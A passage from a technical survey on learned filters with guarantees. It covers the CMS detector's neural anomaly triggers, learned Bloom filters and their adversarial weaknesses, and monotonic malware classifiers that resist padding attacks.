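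The guarantee still depends on the model of the vehicle and on the tools that produce the circuit. Daisy cannot handle loops, so Teuber and colleagues expand them into long lists of instructions before the analysis and restore them afterwards. An error in these conversions or in the hardware compiler could produce a circuit that exceeds δ, and the safety proof would not reveal it.

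## Anomaly filters in the CMS particle detector

In the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, or once every 25 nanoseconds. The data from one crossing is called an event. The Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), one of the LHC's detectors, has nearly 100 million channels and produces far more data than can be stored, so its trigger system selects which events to keep within microseconds. In 2024, CMS began using two neural networks in the trigger to look for unusual events. Each produces its output in less than a tenth of a microsecond, compared with almost 6 microseconds for the cruise-control circuits of Teuber and colleagues.

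### A deadline of 4 microseconds

*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes the trigger's two levels. The first level consists of FPGAs and has 4 microseconds to decide whether to keep each event. It reduces the 40 million events a second to about 100,000. The second level runs software on a large group of computers and keeps about 1,000 events a second for storage.

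The 4 microseconds are a hard deadline because the detector can hold an event's full data only for a fixed time. Another 160 crossings take place in that time, so the first level has to work on many events at once. Each circuit passes on its result and then takes the next event. A filter therefore has to finish processing each event in time and accept a new one every 25 nanoseconds.

Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that events the trigger rejects are lost permanently. A fault in the trigger itself can be even worse. Zipper (2023) warns in *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* that any error can lead to "dead time", during which the detector loses all data.

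Most of the first level consists of rules that physicists wrote, such as accepting any event with a muon above a certain momentum. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) counts 141 of these rules. The first level keeps an event if at least one rule accepts it. If an unknown particle leaves a pattern that none of the rules covers, CMS keeps no record of it.

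The two learned filters add to these rules without replacing any, so a poor filter can't make the trigger reject an event that a rule has accepted. It can still do harm by accepting too many events, because the second level can handle only about 100,000 a second.

### How AXOL1TL scores an event

AXOL1TL (pronounced "axolotl") runs at the end of the first level, after other circuits have identified the particles in the event. Its input is a list of up to 19 objects: ten jets (narrow sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, four muons, and the missing momentum (an imbalance that suggests something escaped undetected). The list gives each object's momentum and direction.

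The network is an autoencoder, made up of an encoder that compresses the list into a few numbers and a decoder that learns to rebuild the list from them. CMS trains it on zero-bias data, which are events recorded at random, whatever they contain. Almost all of these events are ordinary, so the network learns to compress ordinary events well and tends to do worse on unusual ones.

AXOL1TL uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of eight hidden values. During training, the decoder receives random numbers drawn from these eight distributions. Zipper gives the quantity that training minimises, where x is the input, x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction and β balances the two terms:

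(1 − β) ‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The second term applies to each hidden value and is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. With σ = 1 and μ = 3, it is 4.5. Training therefore pushes the means towards zero unless larger means improve the decoder's output enough to offset the increase in this term. Ordinary events usually end up with means close to zero, and unusual ones with means further away.

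This allowed CMS to leave the decoder out of the trigger. The version that ran in 2024 computes only the means and adds up their squares:

score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

The score is 2 if all eight means are 0.5, and 33.5 if two of them are 4 instead. Quinnan (2025) notes that using only the encoder halves the network's size and latency. Zipper reports that the shorter formula did not affect performance. But training does not guarantee that every unusual event has means far from zero, because the network is trained on hardly any such events.

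CMS changed the anomaly score in 2025. The fifth version of AXOL1TL uses the squared reconstruction error, Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where xᵢ′ is the network's reconstruction of the input xᵢ (Giacalone, 2026, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*). This score directly measures how badly the network rebuilds its input, but the circuit has to go back to computing a reconstruction.

The fifth version also adds a network that extracts features from the event. Its training method, VICReg, teaches the network to produce similar features for slightly altered copies of the same event, while keeping the features varied and preventing them from duplicating each other. At the same output rate, the fifth version accepted more events than the fourth for most types of simulated new physics. Because the two versions rank events differently, thresholds and measurements for the old score do not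 apply to the new one.

### CICADA: a small network trained on a large one's scores

CICADA runs earlier in the trigger, before other circuits have identified any particles. Its input comes from the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy. The trigger combines 4,032 calorimeter towers into 252 regions, which form an image of 18 by 14 pixels. Because CICADA uses this image instead of the list of particles, it can respond to patterns that the list leaves out.

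An autoencoder for such images was too large for the trigger. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) gives its size as about 300,000 parameters. CMS used knowledge distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the output of a large one, the teacher. The teacher rebuilds each image, and its score is the mean squared error over the 252 pixels. The student learns to predict that score directly from the image, without rebuilding it, and only the student runs in the trigger.

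The student's training target is log(32 × error), rounded to a fixed number of bits. The logarithm makes the scores easier to learn by narrowing their range. With natural logarithms, errors of 1 and 1,000 become about 3.5 and 10.4.

A student that trained only on random events would see almost no high scores and could not learn to predict them. CMS therefore adds events with known high scores to the training data, a technique called outlier exposure. In their study, Gerlach and colleagues used simulated events with pairs of top quarks. The choice of added events influences what the student learns to score highly.

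A student can match its teacher on ordinary events but fail on rare ones. Gerlach and colleagues also tested a student made of simple logic gates, which reproduced the teacher's scores reasonably well on random events but poorly on top-quark events. Their main measure of agreement compares the overall distributions of the two networks' scores. These distributions could be identical even if the two gave their high scores to different events.

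### From a trained network to a circuit

Both filters use short fixed-point numbers, because each extra bit takes up space on the chip. Rounding a finished network to a few bits can make it much less accurate, so CMS uses quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training. For example, if the format can store only multiples of 0.125, the network rounds a weight of 0.337 to 0.375 whenever it computes an output. The training program keeps the precise value and adjusts it in small steps, while the other weights adapt to the rounded value.

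The program hls4ml then converts the network into C++ code, and a compiler turns the code into a circuit. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of doing this. The fastest builds the weights into the circuit, so the circuit does not have to fetch them from memory. The compiler can drop multiplications by zero and replace others with simpler operations, such as shifting the bits two places to multiply by 4.

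The reuse factor sets how many multiplications each multiplier performs per event. A layer with 64 inputs and 32 units needs 2,048 multiplications. With a reuse factor of 1, the circuit needs 2,048 multipliers and can accept a new event every clock cycle. With a reuse factor of 4, it needs 512 multipliers but can accept a new event only every four cycles. At CICADA's clock rate of 160 MHz, four cycles take exactly 25 nanoseconds, so a higher reuse factor would be too slow for the LHC. AXOL1TL runs at 40 MHz and has to accept a new event every cycle.

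These are the figures for the filters on a Virtex-7 FPGA, as the CMS Collaboration lists them:

| | AXOL1TL | CICADA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,187 | 4,112 |
| Clock cycles per answer | 2 | 13 |
| Latency | 50 ns | 81.25 ns |
| Lookup tables (general logic) | 18,961 (4.3%) | 85,005 (19.6%) |
| Flip-flops (registers) | 424 (0.05%) | 119,509 (14%) |
| Memory blocks | 0 | 177.5 (12%) |
| Dedicated multiplier blocks | 0 | 764 (21%) |

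The 100 MHz processor from the first section would complete five cycles in 50 nanoseconds, enough for two multiply-adds. AXOL1TL performs roughly 2,000 in that time because its circuit does them in parallel.

The filters' latency is the same for every event, so the engineers do not need the WCET analysis that a processor requires. The circuits have no instructions to load and no other programs to wait for, and every event passes through the same stages. Even complicated functions take constant time, because hls4ml stores their results in a table. The latency is therefore the number of cycles times the cycle length, for example 13 × 6.25 = 81.25 nanoseconds. The engineers only have to make sure that the slowest signal in each stage arrives before the next clock tick, and the design software checks this.

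Future versions may need much less space. Gerlach and colleagues tried a training method that learns a separate number of bits for each weight and removes the weight if that number reaches zero. Their smallest student trained this way needed 24,947 lookup tables, no multiplier blocks and 8 cycles, compared with 159,447 lookup tables, 697 multiplier blocks and 16 cycles for a student trained with the standard method. The smaller one was about as good at detecting top-quark events. These hardware figures are estimates made before the design software placed and wired the circuits, so the real savings may differ.

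### Comparing the circuit with its software model

Because the filters use fixed-point arithmetic, engineers can compare each circuit bit for bit with a software emulator. They can also use the emulator to study the filters on recorded events without access to the trigger.

An exact match requires both versions to use the same number formats at every step, including for intermediate sums. If a sum exceeds the range of its format, the circuit returns a wrong value. Schulte and colleagues explain that hls4ml can now choose the formats with interval arithmetic, which also gives quick bounds for the ACAS Xu networks. For example, if a unit has weights 3, −2 and 5 and inputs between 0 and 255, its sum lies between −510 and 2,040. A signed 12-bit number, which runs from −2,048 to 2,047, can always hold that sum. This rules out overflow for every permitted input but does not show whether the score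 is useful.

Zipper describes two 2023 tests of AXOL1TL. In the first, a simulation of the circuit and a separate emulator processed the same recorded events at four thresholds. Their decisions matched for every event, and both accepted 3,331 events at the lowest threshold, 2,618 at the second and 29 at the third. No event reached the highest threshold, so the test did not show that the circuit would accept an event that did.

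The second test used the test crate, a copy of the trigger's final stage that receives the same live data but has no influence on which events CMS keeps. A faulty filter there can't cause dead time. For some events that the real trigger saved, CMS also stored the test crate's decision and later compared it with the emulator's:

| Threshold | Accepted by the circuit | Accepted by the emulator | Decisions that differ |
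|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 250 | 742 | 741 | 19 |
| 25 | 21,236 | 21,229 | 253 |
| 5 | 25,468 | 25,481 | 93 |

The totals agree much better than the individual decisions. At a threshold of 250, the totals differ by one event, but the circuit accepted ten events that the emulator rejected, and the emulator accepted nine that the circuit rejected. Zipper puts the mismatches at less than 1%. As a share of accepted events, they are 2.6% at this threshold and 1.2% at the next lower one. Most of the mismatches had scores close to a threshold, which led Zipper to suspect a rounding problem.

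This matters little for the filter's purpose, since an event just above the threshold is hardly more interesting than one just below. But it shows that perfect agreement in simulation does not guarantee perfect agreement in the detector. Gandrakota describes the 2024 circuits as carefully tuned for bit-exactness and compares the distributions of their scores with those of the trained networks. Mismatches that cancel out in the distributions would show up only in an event-by-event comparison.

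### Thresholds that fix the output rate

CMS physicists decide how many events a second a filter may accept, then choose the threshold that gives this rate. They use this method because they don't know what score an unknown particle would produce, so they can't calculate the right threshold in advance.

Suppose the filter may accept 250 of the 40 million events each second, or 6.25 in a million. The engineers score 10 million zero-bias events and set the threshold so that about 62 score above it. A count of 62 varies by about √62, or 8, from sample to sample, so the rate is uncertain by about 13%. For the 2023 version, CMS had 10.5 million events and used half for training and half to set the thresholds. With 5.25 million events, about 33 would score above the threshold, and the uncertainty would be about 17%.

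Reducing the uncertainty to 1% takes 10,000 events above the threshold, and therefore 1.6 billion zero-bias events. The test crate processes every crossing, so at 250 events a second above the threshold, it counts 10,000 in 40 seconds. Engineers can then correct the threshold before the filter goes live.

The fraction in the example also depends on how many crossings produce collisions. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) gives a maximum collision rate of 30 MHz, which would raise the fraction to about 8.3 in a million.

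CMS tested AXOL1TL with five thresholds, from very loose to very tight. It stored events above the middle threshold with minimal information and fully reconstructed those above the very tight one. ATLAS, another LHC detector, has been more cautious with its own anomaly filter, GELATO. Giacalone reports that GELATO's first level accepts one event a second, while the target is 500.

### Monitoring for drift

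A threshold gives the intended rate only while new data resemble the data used to set it. Several proton collisions usually happen in the same crossing, which is called pileup. Gandrakota reports a pileup of 62 for the 2023 training data. Both filters tend to give higher scores to events with many particles, so more pileup can raise the rate even if nothing unusual happens. Ageing or faulty detector parts can also change the scores.

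CMS monitors the anomaly filters' rates during data taking. The system that Zipper describes averages them over about 20 seconds and shows them next to the rate of a conventional muon trigger. If both rise together, the beams have probably changed. If only the filter's rate rises, the cause is more likely the filter or its inputs. In a 2023 test, a version of AXOL1TL trained on data from 2018 behaved consistently during part of an LHC run, and Gandrakota reports stable rates for June 2024.

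Rate monitoring detects some faults much better than others. If noise in the calorimeter gives a high score to one event in 100,000, the filter accepts an extra 400 events a second, which would be obvious because it normally accepts 250. But if part of the calorimeter stops working, the filter may miss unusual events in that area while its total rate barely changes.

### What the filters selected in 2024

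According to the CMS note of August 2026, the filters selected more than four billion events in 2024. Almost 740 million of these were unique, meaning that no other first-level algorithm accepted them, so CMS would have lost them without the filters. The CMS Collaboration breaks the numbers down by threshold. Luminosity, in inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹), measures how many collisions the detector recorded while the filter was running.

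| Filter and threshold | Luminosity | Events | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 54.7 fb⁻¹ | 4,216 million | 737.5 million | 17.5% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 54.7 fb⁻¹ | 2,617 million | 318.1 million | 12.2% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 54.7 fb⁻¹ | 948 million | 47.7 million | 5.0% |
| CICADA, medium | 0.59 fb⁻¹ | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17.3% |
| CICADA, tight | 0.59 fb⁻¹ | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 10.2% |
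| CICADA, very tight | 0.95 fb⁻¹ | 13.5 million | 3.5 million | 25.5% |

The rows overlap because an event above the tight threshold is also above the medium one. Nearly all the events come from AXOL1TL. CICADA's medium threshold was active for only about 1% as much luminosity, so the results provide far less evidence of how CICADA performs over a long period.

As AXOL1TL's threshold rises, the conventional rules miss a smaller share of the events it accepts. Its highest-scoring events tend to contain many particles and a lot of energy, and the conventional rules already accept most of them. The events that only AXOL1TL accepts have less energy and fall below the limits of the conventional rules. According to Vami, these events make up less than 1% of the first level's total output.

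There is some evidence that the scores reflect real physics. When physicists plotted the combined mass of muon pairs in the AXOL1TL events, they saw clear peaks for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. The filter had no information about either, and it favoured the rarer Z boson more strongly. Kennedy (2025) reports that high CICADA scores pick out top-quark events in real data.

Simulations also suggest that the filters can help find new particles. Zipper considers a hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson into two lighter particles, which then decay into four bottom quarks. Adding AXOL1TL to the 2023 trigger increased the number of such events accepted by 46% when the filter accepted 1,000 events a second in total, and by 133% when it accepted 10,000. If the conventional rules accepted 10 out of 100 such events, a 46% gain would raise this to about 15, so the trigger would still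 lose most of them.

### Events the filters miss

CMS controls the timing of the filters through the circuit and their output rate through the threshold. There is no proof of which events they miss. According to the CMS note, the training data, inputs and network design all introduce some bias, although the filters are meant to work without assumptions about new physics. The note also states that the filters need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining, and that only a statistical analysis of many events can show whether the new data contain evidence of unknown physics.

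Both filters will unavoidably miss some anomalies because their inputs leave out information. AXOL1TL receives at most 19 objects, so two events that differ only in what this list leaves out get the same score. CICADA adds up the energy of 16 towers for each pixel, so it cannot distinguish a narrow deposit from a wide one within those towers. An event in which an unknown particle leaves only a few low-energy traces could get a low score from both.

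The solvers that check the ACAS Xu networks might be able to prove some properties of AXOL1TL, which has about a sixth as many parameters as one of those networks but many more inputs. One candidate is that raising a jet's momentum never lowers the score. Physicists care most that the filter accepts events unlike anything known, but nobody can write that property down as a specification, and simulated signals only test the filter on particles that someone has already thought of.

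Checking a sample of rejected events cannot settle the question either. If physicists examined 10 million random rejected events and found nothing new, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10 million rejected events contain something new. At 40 million events a second, the filters could still miss up to 12 such events a second, or about a million in a full day of collisions.

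## Learned Bloom filters

The CMS filters come with no proof of which events they miss. A learned Bloom filter also relies on a trained classifier, but a short proof shows that it never misses an item in its set.

A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item belongs to a stored set, whose items are called keys. The filter always returns "yes" for a key and usually returns "no" for anything else. Databases keep Bloom filters in memory to avoid searching the disk for records that don't exist, and security software can use them to check web addresses against a list of phishing pages. In a database, a wrong "yes" causes one unnecessary disk search, but a wrong "no" would hide a record that exists.

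### The ordinary Bloom filter

The filter has an array of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions. Each hash function maps an item to a position in the array that looks random but is always the same for that item. To store a key, the program sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look up an item, it checks the item's k positions and returns "yes" if all the bits there are 1 and "no" otherwise. Bits never change back to 0, so every stored key gets a "yes". An item that was never stored gets a wrong "yes" only if the stored keys happen to have set all k of its bits.

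If a fraction ρ of the bits is 1, the probability of this is ρᵏ. The filter makes the best use of its memory when half the bits are 1. The false positive rate is then ε = (1/2)ᵏ, and the filter needs

log₂(1/ε) / ln 2 bits per key.

For a false-positive rate of 1%, a standard Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per key, however long the keys are, so one million keys need about 1.20 MB.

### A classifier with a backup

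Hash functions ignore patterns in the keys, such as those in phishing addresses. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed using these patterns to save memory. A trained classifier f gives each item a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least a chosen threshold τ, the answer is "yes". Otherwise the program looks up the item in a smaller Bloom filter, the backup, which holds every key that scores below τ.

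This design never rejects a stored key. If a key x has f(x) ≥ τ, the classifier accepts it. If f(x) < τ, x is in the backup Bloom filter, which always returns "yes" for a key it holds. The proof doesn't depend on how good f is, so it holds even for a network with random weights. Training affects only the memory and the false positives. Safety Nets for collision avoidance also store the cases that a network gets wrong.

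The proof has two conditions. First, f must give a key the same score at lookup as it did when engineers built the filter. Suppose a key scored just above τ on the server that built the filter, so it is not in the backup. If a phone adds the same numbers in a different order, rounding can push the score just below τ, and the backup will probably return "no". Engineers can avoid this by using identical integer arithmetic on both machines, or by also storing keys that score slightly above τ.

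The classifier's inputs for each key must also stay the same after the filter is built. Kraska and colleagues suggest adding inputs such as a domain's registration record, and expect the filter to still have no false negatives. But the owner of a phishing page can change that record later, which may lower the page's score and cause a false negative.

The second condition is that the set of keys has not changed, unless the backup has changed with it. Mitzenmacher (2019) explains in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* that new keys are easy to handle, because the program can add them to the backup if the filter does not already accept them. The program cannot remove keys from the filter, so a key deleted from the set becomes a false positive. If the engineers retrain the classifier, they must also rebuild the backup from the full list of keys, so they need to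 have kept that list.

Some newer designs give up the guarantee on purpose. *Learning Filters with Certainty* (Banoun, Menasché and Rottenstreich, 2026) uses a backup filter that stores counters instead of single bits. An item with higher counters is more likely to be a key, and the filter rejects items whose probability is too low. In one simulation, an item whose counters were all 1 had a 34% chance of being a key. With a threshold of 50%, such a filter used alone would remove about 39% of the false positives but also reject about 16% of the keys. This can be reasonable for a cache, where both errors only cause delays, but not for a list of phishing pages.

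### How small the classifier must be

Let F be the probability that the classifier accepts a non-key, and B the false positive rate of the backup. A non-key gets a wrong "yes" if the classifier accepts it, or if the classifier rejects it and the backup accepts it. The overall rate is therefore

F + (1 − F)B.

Suppose the classifier misses half of one million keys at a false positive rate F of 0.5%. If the backup filter's false positive rate B is also 0.5%, the overall rate is 0.9975%. The backup filter holds 500,000 keys at about 11 bits each, or 0.69 MB. An ordinary filter for all one million keys needs 1.20 MB at the same overall rate, so the learned filter saves memory only if the classifier takes less than about 0.51 MB.

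Kraska and colleagues tested the design on 1.7 million phishing addresses. Their classifier was a small recurrent network, which reads an address one character at a time, and took only 0.026 MB. With F at 0.5%, it missed 55% of the keys. The whole structure took 1.31 MB instead of 2.04 MB, a saving of 36%. For an overall rate of 0.1%, the saving fell to 15%, because the stricter threshold made the classifier miss 76% of the keys.

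The saving also depended on the non-keys, which were a mixture of random addresses and legitimate ones that resemble phishing pages. The saving at 1% was 60% with only random addresses and 21% with only the lookalikes.

### False positives depend on the queries

An ordinary Bloom filter has nearly the same false positive rate for any set of distinct non-keys chosen without knowledge of the hash functions, so engineers can measure the rate on one test set and rely on it for others. Mitzenmacher points out that they can't do this with a learned Bloom filter, because its classifier accepts some kinds of non-keys far more often than others.

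Mitzenmacher gives an example in which the items are the whole numbers below one million. Of the 1,000 keys, 500 lie between 1,000 and 2,000, and the rest are spread over the other numbers. The classifier accepts everything between 1,000 and 2,000, and the backup filter has a false positive rate of 0.02%. He puts the overall false positive rate at 0.04% for random queries and 0.22% for random queries below 100,000. Both figures are too low. The classifier accepts about 500 non-keys, so the correct rates are about 0.07% and 0.52%. If every query falls between 1,000 and 2,000, the false positive rate is 100%.

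Mitzenmacher proves that a measured rate does carry over to future queries if they come from the same distribution as the test set. The probability that the two rates differ by δ or more is at most

2e^(−δ²T/2) + 2e^(−δ²Q/2)

for T test queries and Q future ones. To be 95% sure of a difference below 0.1 percentage points, this formula requires about 8.8 million queries in each set. That is very cautious. For a rate near 1%, the usual normal approximation gives about 76,000.

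More test data does not help if the distribution of queries changes. Mitzenmacher expects queries in security applications to resemble the keys, which is the worst case for the classifier. A phishing filter tested on random addresses could therefore perform much worse for someone who mostly visits banking sites.

Repeated queries can also make a learned filter's false positive rate hard to predict. Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026), in *How to Train Your Filter*, tested two learned designs on queries in which a few items appear very often. When they retrained the classifiers and rebuilt the filters three times, using the same queries, the false positive rates ranged from almost zero to nearly 50%. In the distribution they used, the most common item accounts for about 38% of all queries, so the false positive rate can depend on whether the classifier gets that item right. An ordinary filter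 has the same risk, but with a false positive rate of 1%, only one filter in 100 would accept the most common non-key.

### Filters in front and behind

The basic design cannot have a false positive rate below F, however large the backup is. Mitzenmacher's remedy, which he first published in *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (2018), is to put another Bloom filter in front of the classifier. The front filter holds all the keys and rejects most non-keys before the classifier runs. If it lets through a fraction A of the non-keys, the overall rate is

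A × (F + (1 − F)B).

In the example with one million keys, a front filter with A = 10% reduces the overall rate from 1% to 0.1%. It takes 0.60 MB, which brings the total to 1.29 MB plus the classifier. An ordinary filter for 0.1% takes 1.80 MB, which again leaves 0.51 MB for the classifier. Without the front filter, the overall rate with this classifier could not go below 0.5%. Mitzenmacher shows that the best size for the backup filter is fixed once the classifier is chosen. Any further memory should go to the front filter, because that filter also reduces the classifier's false positives.

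The front filter also limits the effect of unexpected queries. If their sender does not know the hash functions, at most about 10% of distinct non-keys get past it, even if the classifier accepts all of them.

The basic design uses the same backup filter for every item scoring below τ, although an item just below τ is much more likely to be a key than one near zero. *Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter* (2020) divides the scores into several regions, each with its own backup filter. *Fast Construction of Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter with Theoretical Guarantees* (2024) gives the overall false positive rate as the sum of Hᵢfᵢ, where Hᵢ is the share of non-keys in region i and fᵢ is the false positive rate of its backup filter. Memory is proportional to the sum of Gᵢ log₂(1/fᵢ), where Gᵢ is the region's share of keys. It is lowest when each fᵢ equals the target rate times Gᵢ/Hᵢ, up to a maximum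 of 100%.

Suppose the scores below τ in the example split into a middle and a low region:

| Scores | Share of keys | Share of non-keys | Rate of the backup | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 100% (no backup) | 0 |
| Middle | 30% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 0.21 MB |
| Low | 20% | 95% | 0.21% | 0.32 MB |

The overall rate is still 1%, but the backups take 0.53 MB instead of 0.69 MB. The filter still accepts every key, because each one is either in a region without a backup, where the filter accepts everything, or in the backup for its region.

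*Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter* also shows that a front filter gives the same false positive rate for the same memory as a partitioned filter with two regions. The front filter's remaining advantage is speed, since the classifier doesn't have to run on items that the front filter rejects.

### When the saved memory is not worth the time

An ordinary filter with a false-positive rate of 1% checks at most seven bits. For a non-key it checks two on average, because half the bits are 0. The recurrent network that Kraska and colleagues used needs about 2,300 multiply-adds for each character, or 115,000 for an address of 50 characters. The controller in the first section has time for only 25,000 multiply-adds in each period.

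Whether the extra time matters depends on how long the search behind the filter takes. Sato and Matsui (2025), in *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection*, approximate the average time for a non-key as

t + εT,

where t is the time the filter takes to reject an item and T is the time for the full search. Suppose an ordinary filter takes 0.1 microseconds with a rate of 1%, and a learned filter of the same size takes 5 microseconds with a rate of 0.5%. If the search takes 100 microseconds, the averages are 1.1 and 5.5 microseconds, so the learned filter makes the system five times slower. It only pays off if the search takes more than about 1 millisecond.

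Sato and Matsui's own design cuts t by splitting the classifier into up to 100 small decision trees, with Bloom filters between them. An item with a high enough score can leave after any tree, and one last Bloom filter then gives the answer. An optimiser chooses the number of trees and the size of each filter. On one dataset, this design rejected non-keys 14.6 times faster on average than a partitioned filter of about the same size, and up to 65 times faster with other classifiers. It also used up to 17% less memory than the best partitioned filter at the same false positive rate.

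The following table compares some of their results at a rate of 0.1% with what the formula gives for an ordinary filter.

| Keys | Number of keys | Ordinary filter | Cascaded filter, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web addresses | 223,088 | 401 kB | about 220 kB |
| Malicious files | 400,000 | 719 kB | 321 kB |
| Particle collisions with a Higgs signal | 5,829,123 | 10,476 kB | about 9,250 kB |

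The classifier saves about half the memory for addresses and files but only about 12% for the particle data, where keys and non-keys are harder to tell apart. Learned filters are also slow to build. Even a simpler one with a single front filter took 180 to 1.1 million times as long to build as an ordinary filter, so Sato and Matsui recommend learned filters only where memory is scarce and the keys rarely change.

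Their speed gains are averages, so a hard deadline has to allow for items that pass through every stage, as in networks with early exits.

Sabale and colleagues report a much larger slowdown. Lookups in the learned filters took at least 1,000 times as long as in the fastest conventional design they tested, and up to 10,000 times as long in some cases. Most of that time went to running the classifier. But the learned filters ran in Python and the conventional ones in C or C++. Sabale and colleagues argue that the language cannot explain such a large gap, because the classifier took far longer than the backup filters. This is not convincing, because the classifier also ran through a Python library, which adds a large overhead to each single prediction. The prediction itself should take little work, since a balanced decision tree with 1,280 leaves, the largest they used, needs only about 11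 comparisons. However, their times leave out the work of turning an address or a file into the numbers that the classifier reads, which would make the learned filters slower still.

Companies use learned filters where the saving is large enough. The games platform Roblox (2023) uses them when joining large tables, to discard rows without a match before moving data between machines. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) puts the cost saving at 25%.

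### Queries chosen by an attacker

An attacker who finds many false positives can force a database to run thousands of useless searches. Ordinary Bloom filters have this weakness too, because anyone who knows the hash functions can calculate which items get a wrong "yes". Naor and Yogev defined resistance to such attacks in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) and also found a defence that needs extra memory only for a secret key. The program scrambles each item with the key before hashing it, so the attacker cannot predict which bits the program will check.

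Protecting the backup in this way does not protect a learned filter, because an attacker can get false positives from the classifier alone. Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe earlier attacks by Reviriego and colleagues, which made small changes to a known false positive or altered the features the classifier relies on. Each change can produce another item with a high score, which the filter accepts without checking the backup.

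Almashaqbeh and colleagues therefore put a Bloom filter behind each of the classifier's two outcomes. One filter holds the stored items that the classifier accepts, and the other holds those it rejects. Each scrambles items with its own secret key. The classifier only decides which filter to use, so fooling it is no longer enough to cause a false positive. They prove that an attacker who has seen the answers to many queries, and can train the same classifier, still cannot name a new false positive with a probability noticeably above the chosen limit. The proof assumes that the secret keys stay secret, the stored set doesn't change, and the attacker has limited computing power.

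This protection uses up much of the memory that the classifier saved. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1% for every possible query, both filters need a rate of 1% or less. For one million keys, they then take at least 1.20 MB together, as much as an ordinary filter, and the classifier takes additional memory. A weaker guarantee takes less memory. If the filter for accepted keys has a rate of 10% and the other has 0.95%, the average rate on normal queries is still 1%, and an attacker can raise it to at most 10% with new items. The two filters then take 0.90 MB, so the classifier must fit in 0.29 MB to save memory, compared with 0.51 MB without the protection.

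The proof also covers only items that the attacker has not tried before. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 random queries finds about ten false positives and can send them repeatedly, because the filter does not change.

Adaptive filters prevent this. When the database finds that a "yes" was wrong, the filter stores a few more bits about the key that caused the confusion, so that the same query gets a "no" next time. These filters have no learned component, and they guarantee that every non-key gets a wrong "yes" with a probability of at most ε, whatever the earlier queries and answers were. In the tests by Sabale and colleagues, the false positive rate of an adaptive filter stayed low as they repeated more known false positives, while the rates of the learned filters rose. The rates differed by a factor of up to about 1,000.

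An adaptive filter needs access to the full list of keys to correct itself. A database already has that list on disk, but a phone that checks addresses against a phishing list would have to store it or request it over the network.

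## Malware filters with restricted architectures

A learned Bloom filter's guarantee comes from the structure around its classifier. Designers can also restrict the classifier itself, so that a property holds for any weights that training produces. They have done this for malware detectors, which face attackers who can study the detector and change their files until one gets through.

An antivirus program has to classify a file before the user's computer runs it. Static analysis examines the file without running it, for example by listing the text it contains and the system functions it uses. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and records what it does. This reveals more but takes longer. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that protection took 14 minutes in one ransomware outbreak, which is too long for a user waiting to open a file.

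A static detector usually weighs signs that a file is malicious against signs that it is harmless. Attackers exploit this by adding harmless-looking content that the malware never uses. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) tested such additions on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and got 95.4% of malicious files past it. A simpler model that looks for particular six-byte sequences missed every malicious file after 41 sequences were added. To prevent this, a detector must never lower a file's suspicion score when content is added.

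### A score that can only rise

Let x be the list of numbers, or features, that describe a file, and write x ≤ x' if no number in x is larger than the corresponding one in x'. A score f is monotonic if

x ≤ x' implies f(x) ≤ f(x').

If adding content to a file can only raise its feature values, a monotonic filter that blocks the file will also block every version with content added. This holds even if the attacker knows all the filter's weights.

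A neural network is monotonic if it has no negative weights and the activation functions it applies to its weighted sums never decrease. Raising an input then cannot lower any sum in the first layer, so it cannot lower any input to the second layer, and so on to the output. The constants added to the sums can have either sign. To keep the weights from being negative, the training program resets any negative weight to zero after each step. Unlike the proofs for the ACAS Xu networks, this proof needs no solver and remains valid after retraining.

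Take three features that are 1 if present and 0 if not: the file can encrypt other files (x₁), it can delete backups (x₂), and it contains a well-known publisher's licence text (x₃). Suppose an unrestricted filter computes

score = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃

and blocks files that score 4 or more. Ransomware with the first two features scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If its author pastes in the licence text, the score falls to 1 and the file passes. A monotonic filter cannot use a weight of −4. With a weight of zero instead, the score stays at 5.

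But a legitimate backup program may have all three features. The unrestricted filter gives it a score of 1 and lets it through, while the monotonic filter gives it 5 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 6 would let through both the backup program and the ransomware.

Restricting only the last layer is not enough. If a hidden unit computes ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃) and the output layer multiplies the result by 1, adding the licence text still lowers the score from 5 to 1. Fleshman and colleagues write that non-negative weights in the final layer suffice if its inputs are also non-negative, although they restricted every layer of their own networks. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested an Android malware detector with only its output layer restricted. Under their strongest attack, the detector missed every malicious app it had previously detected.

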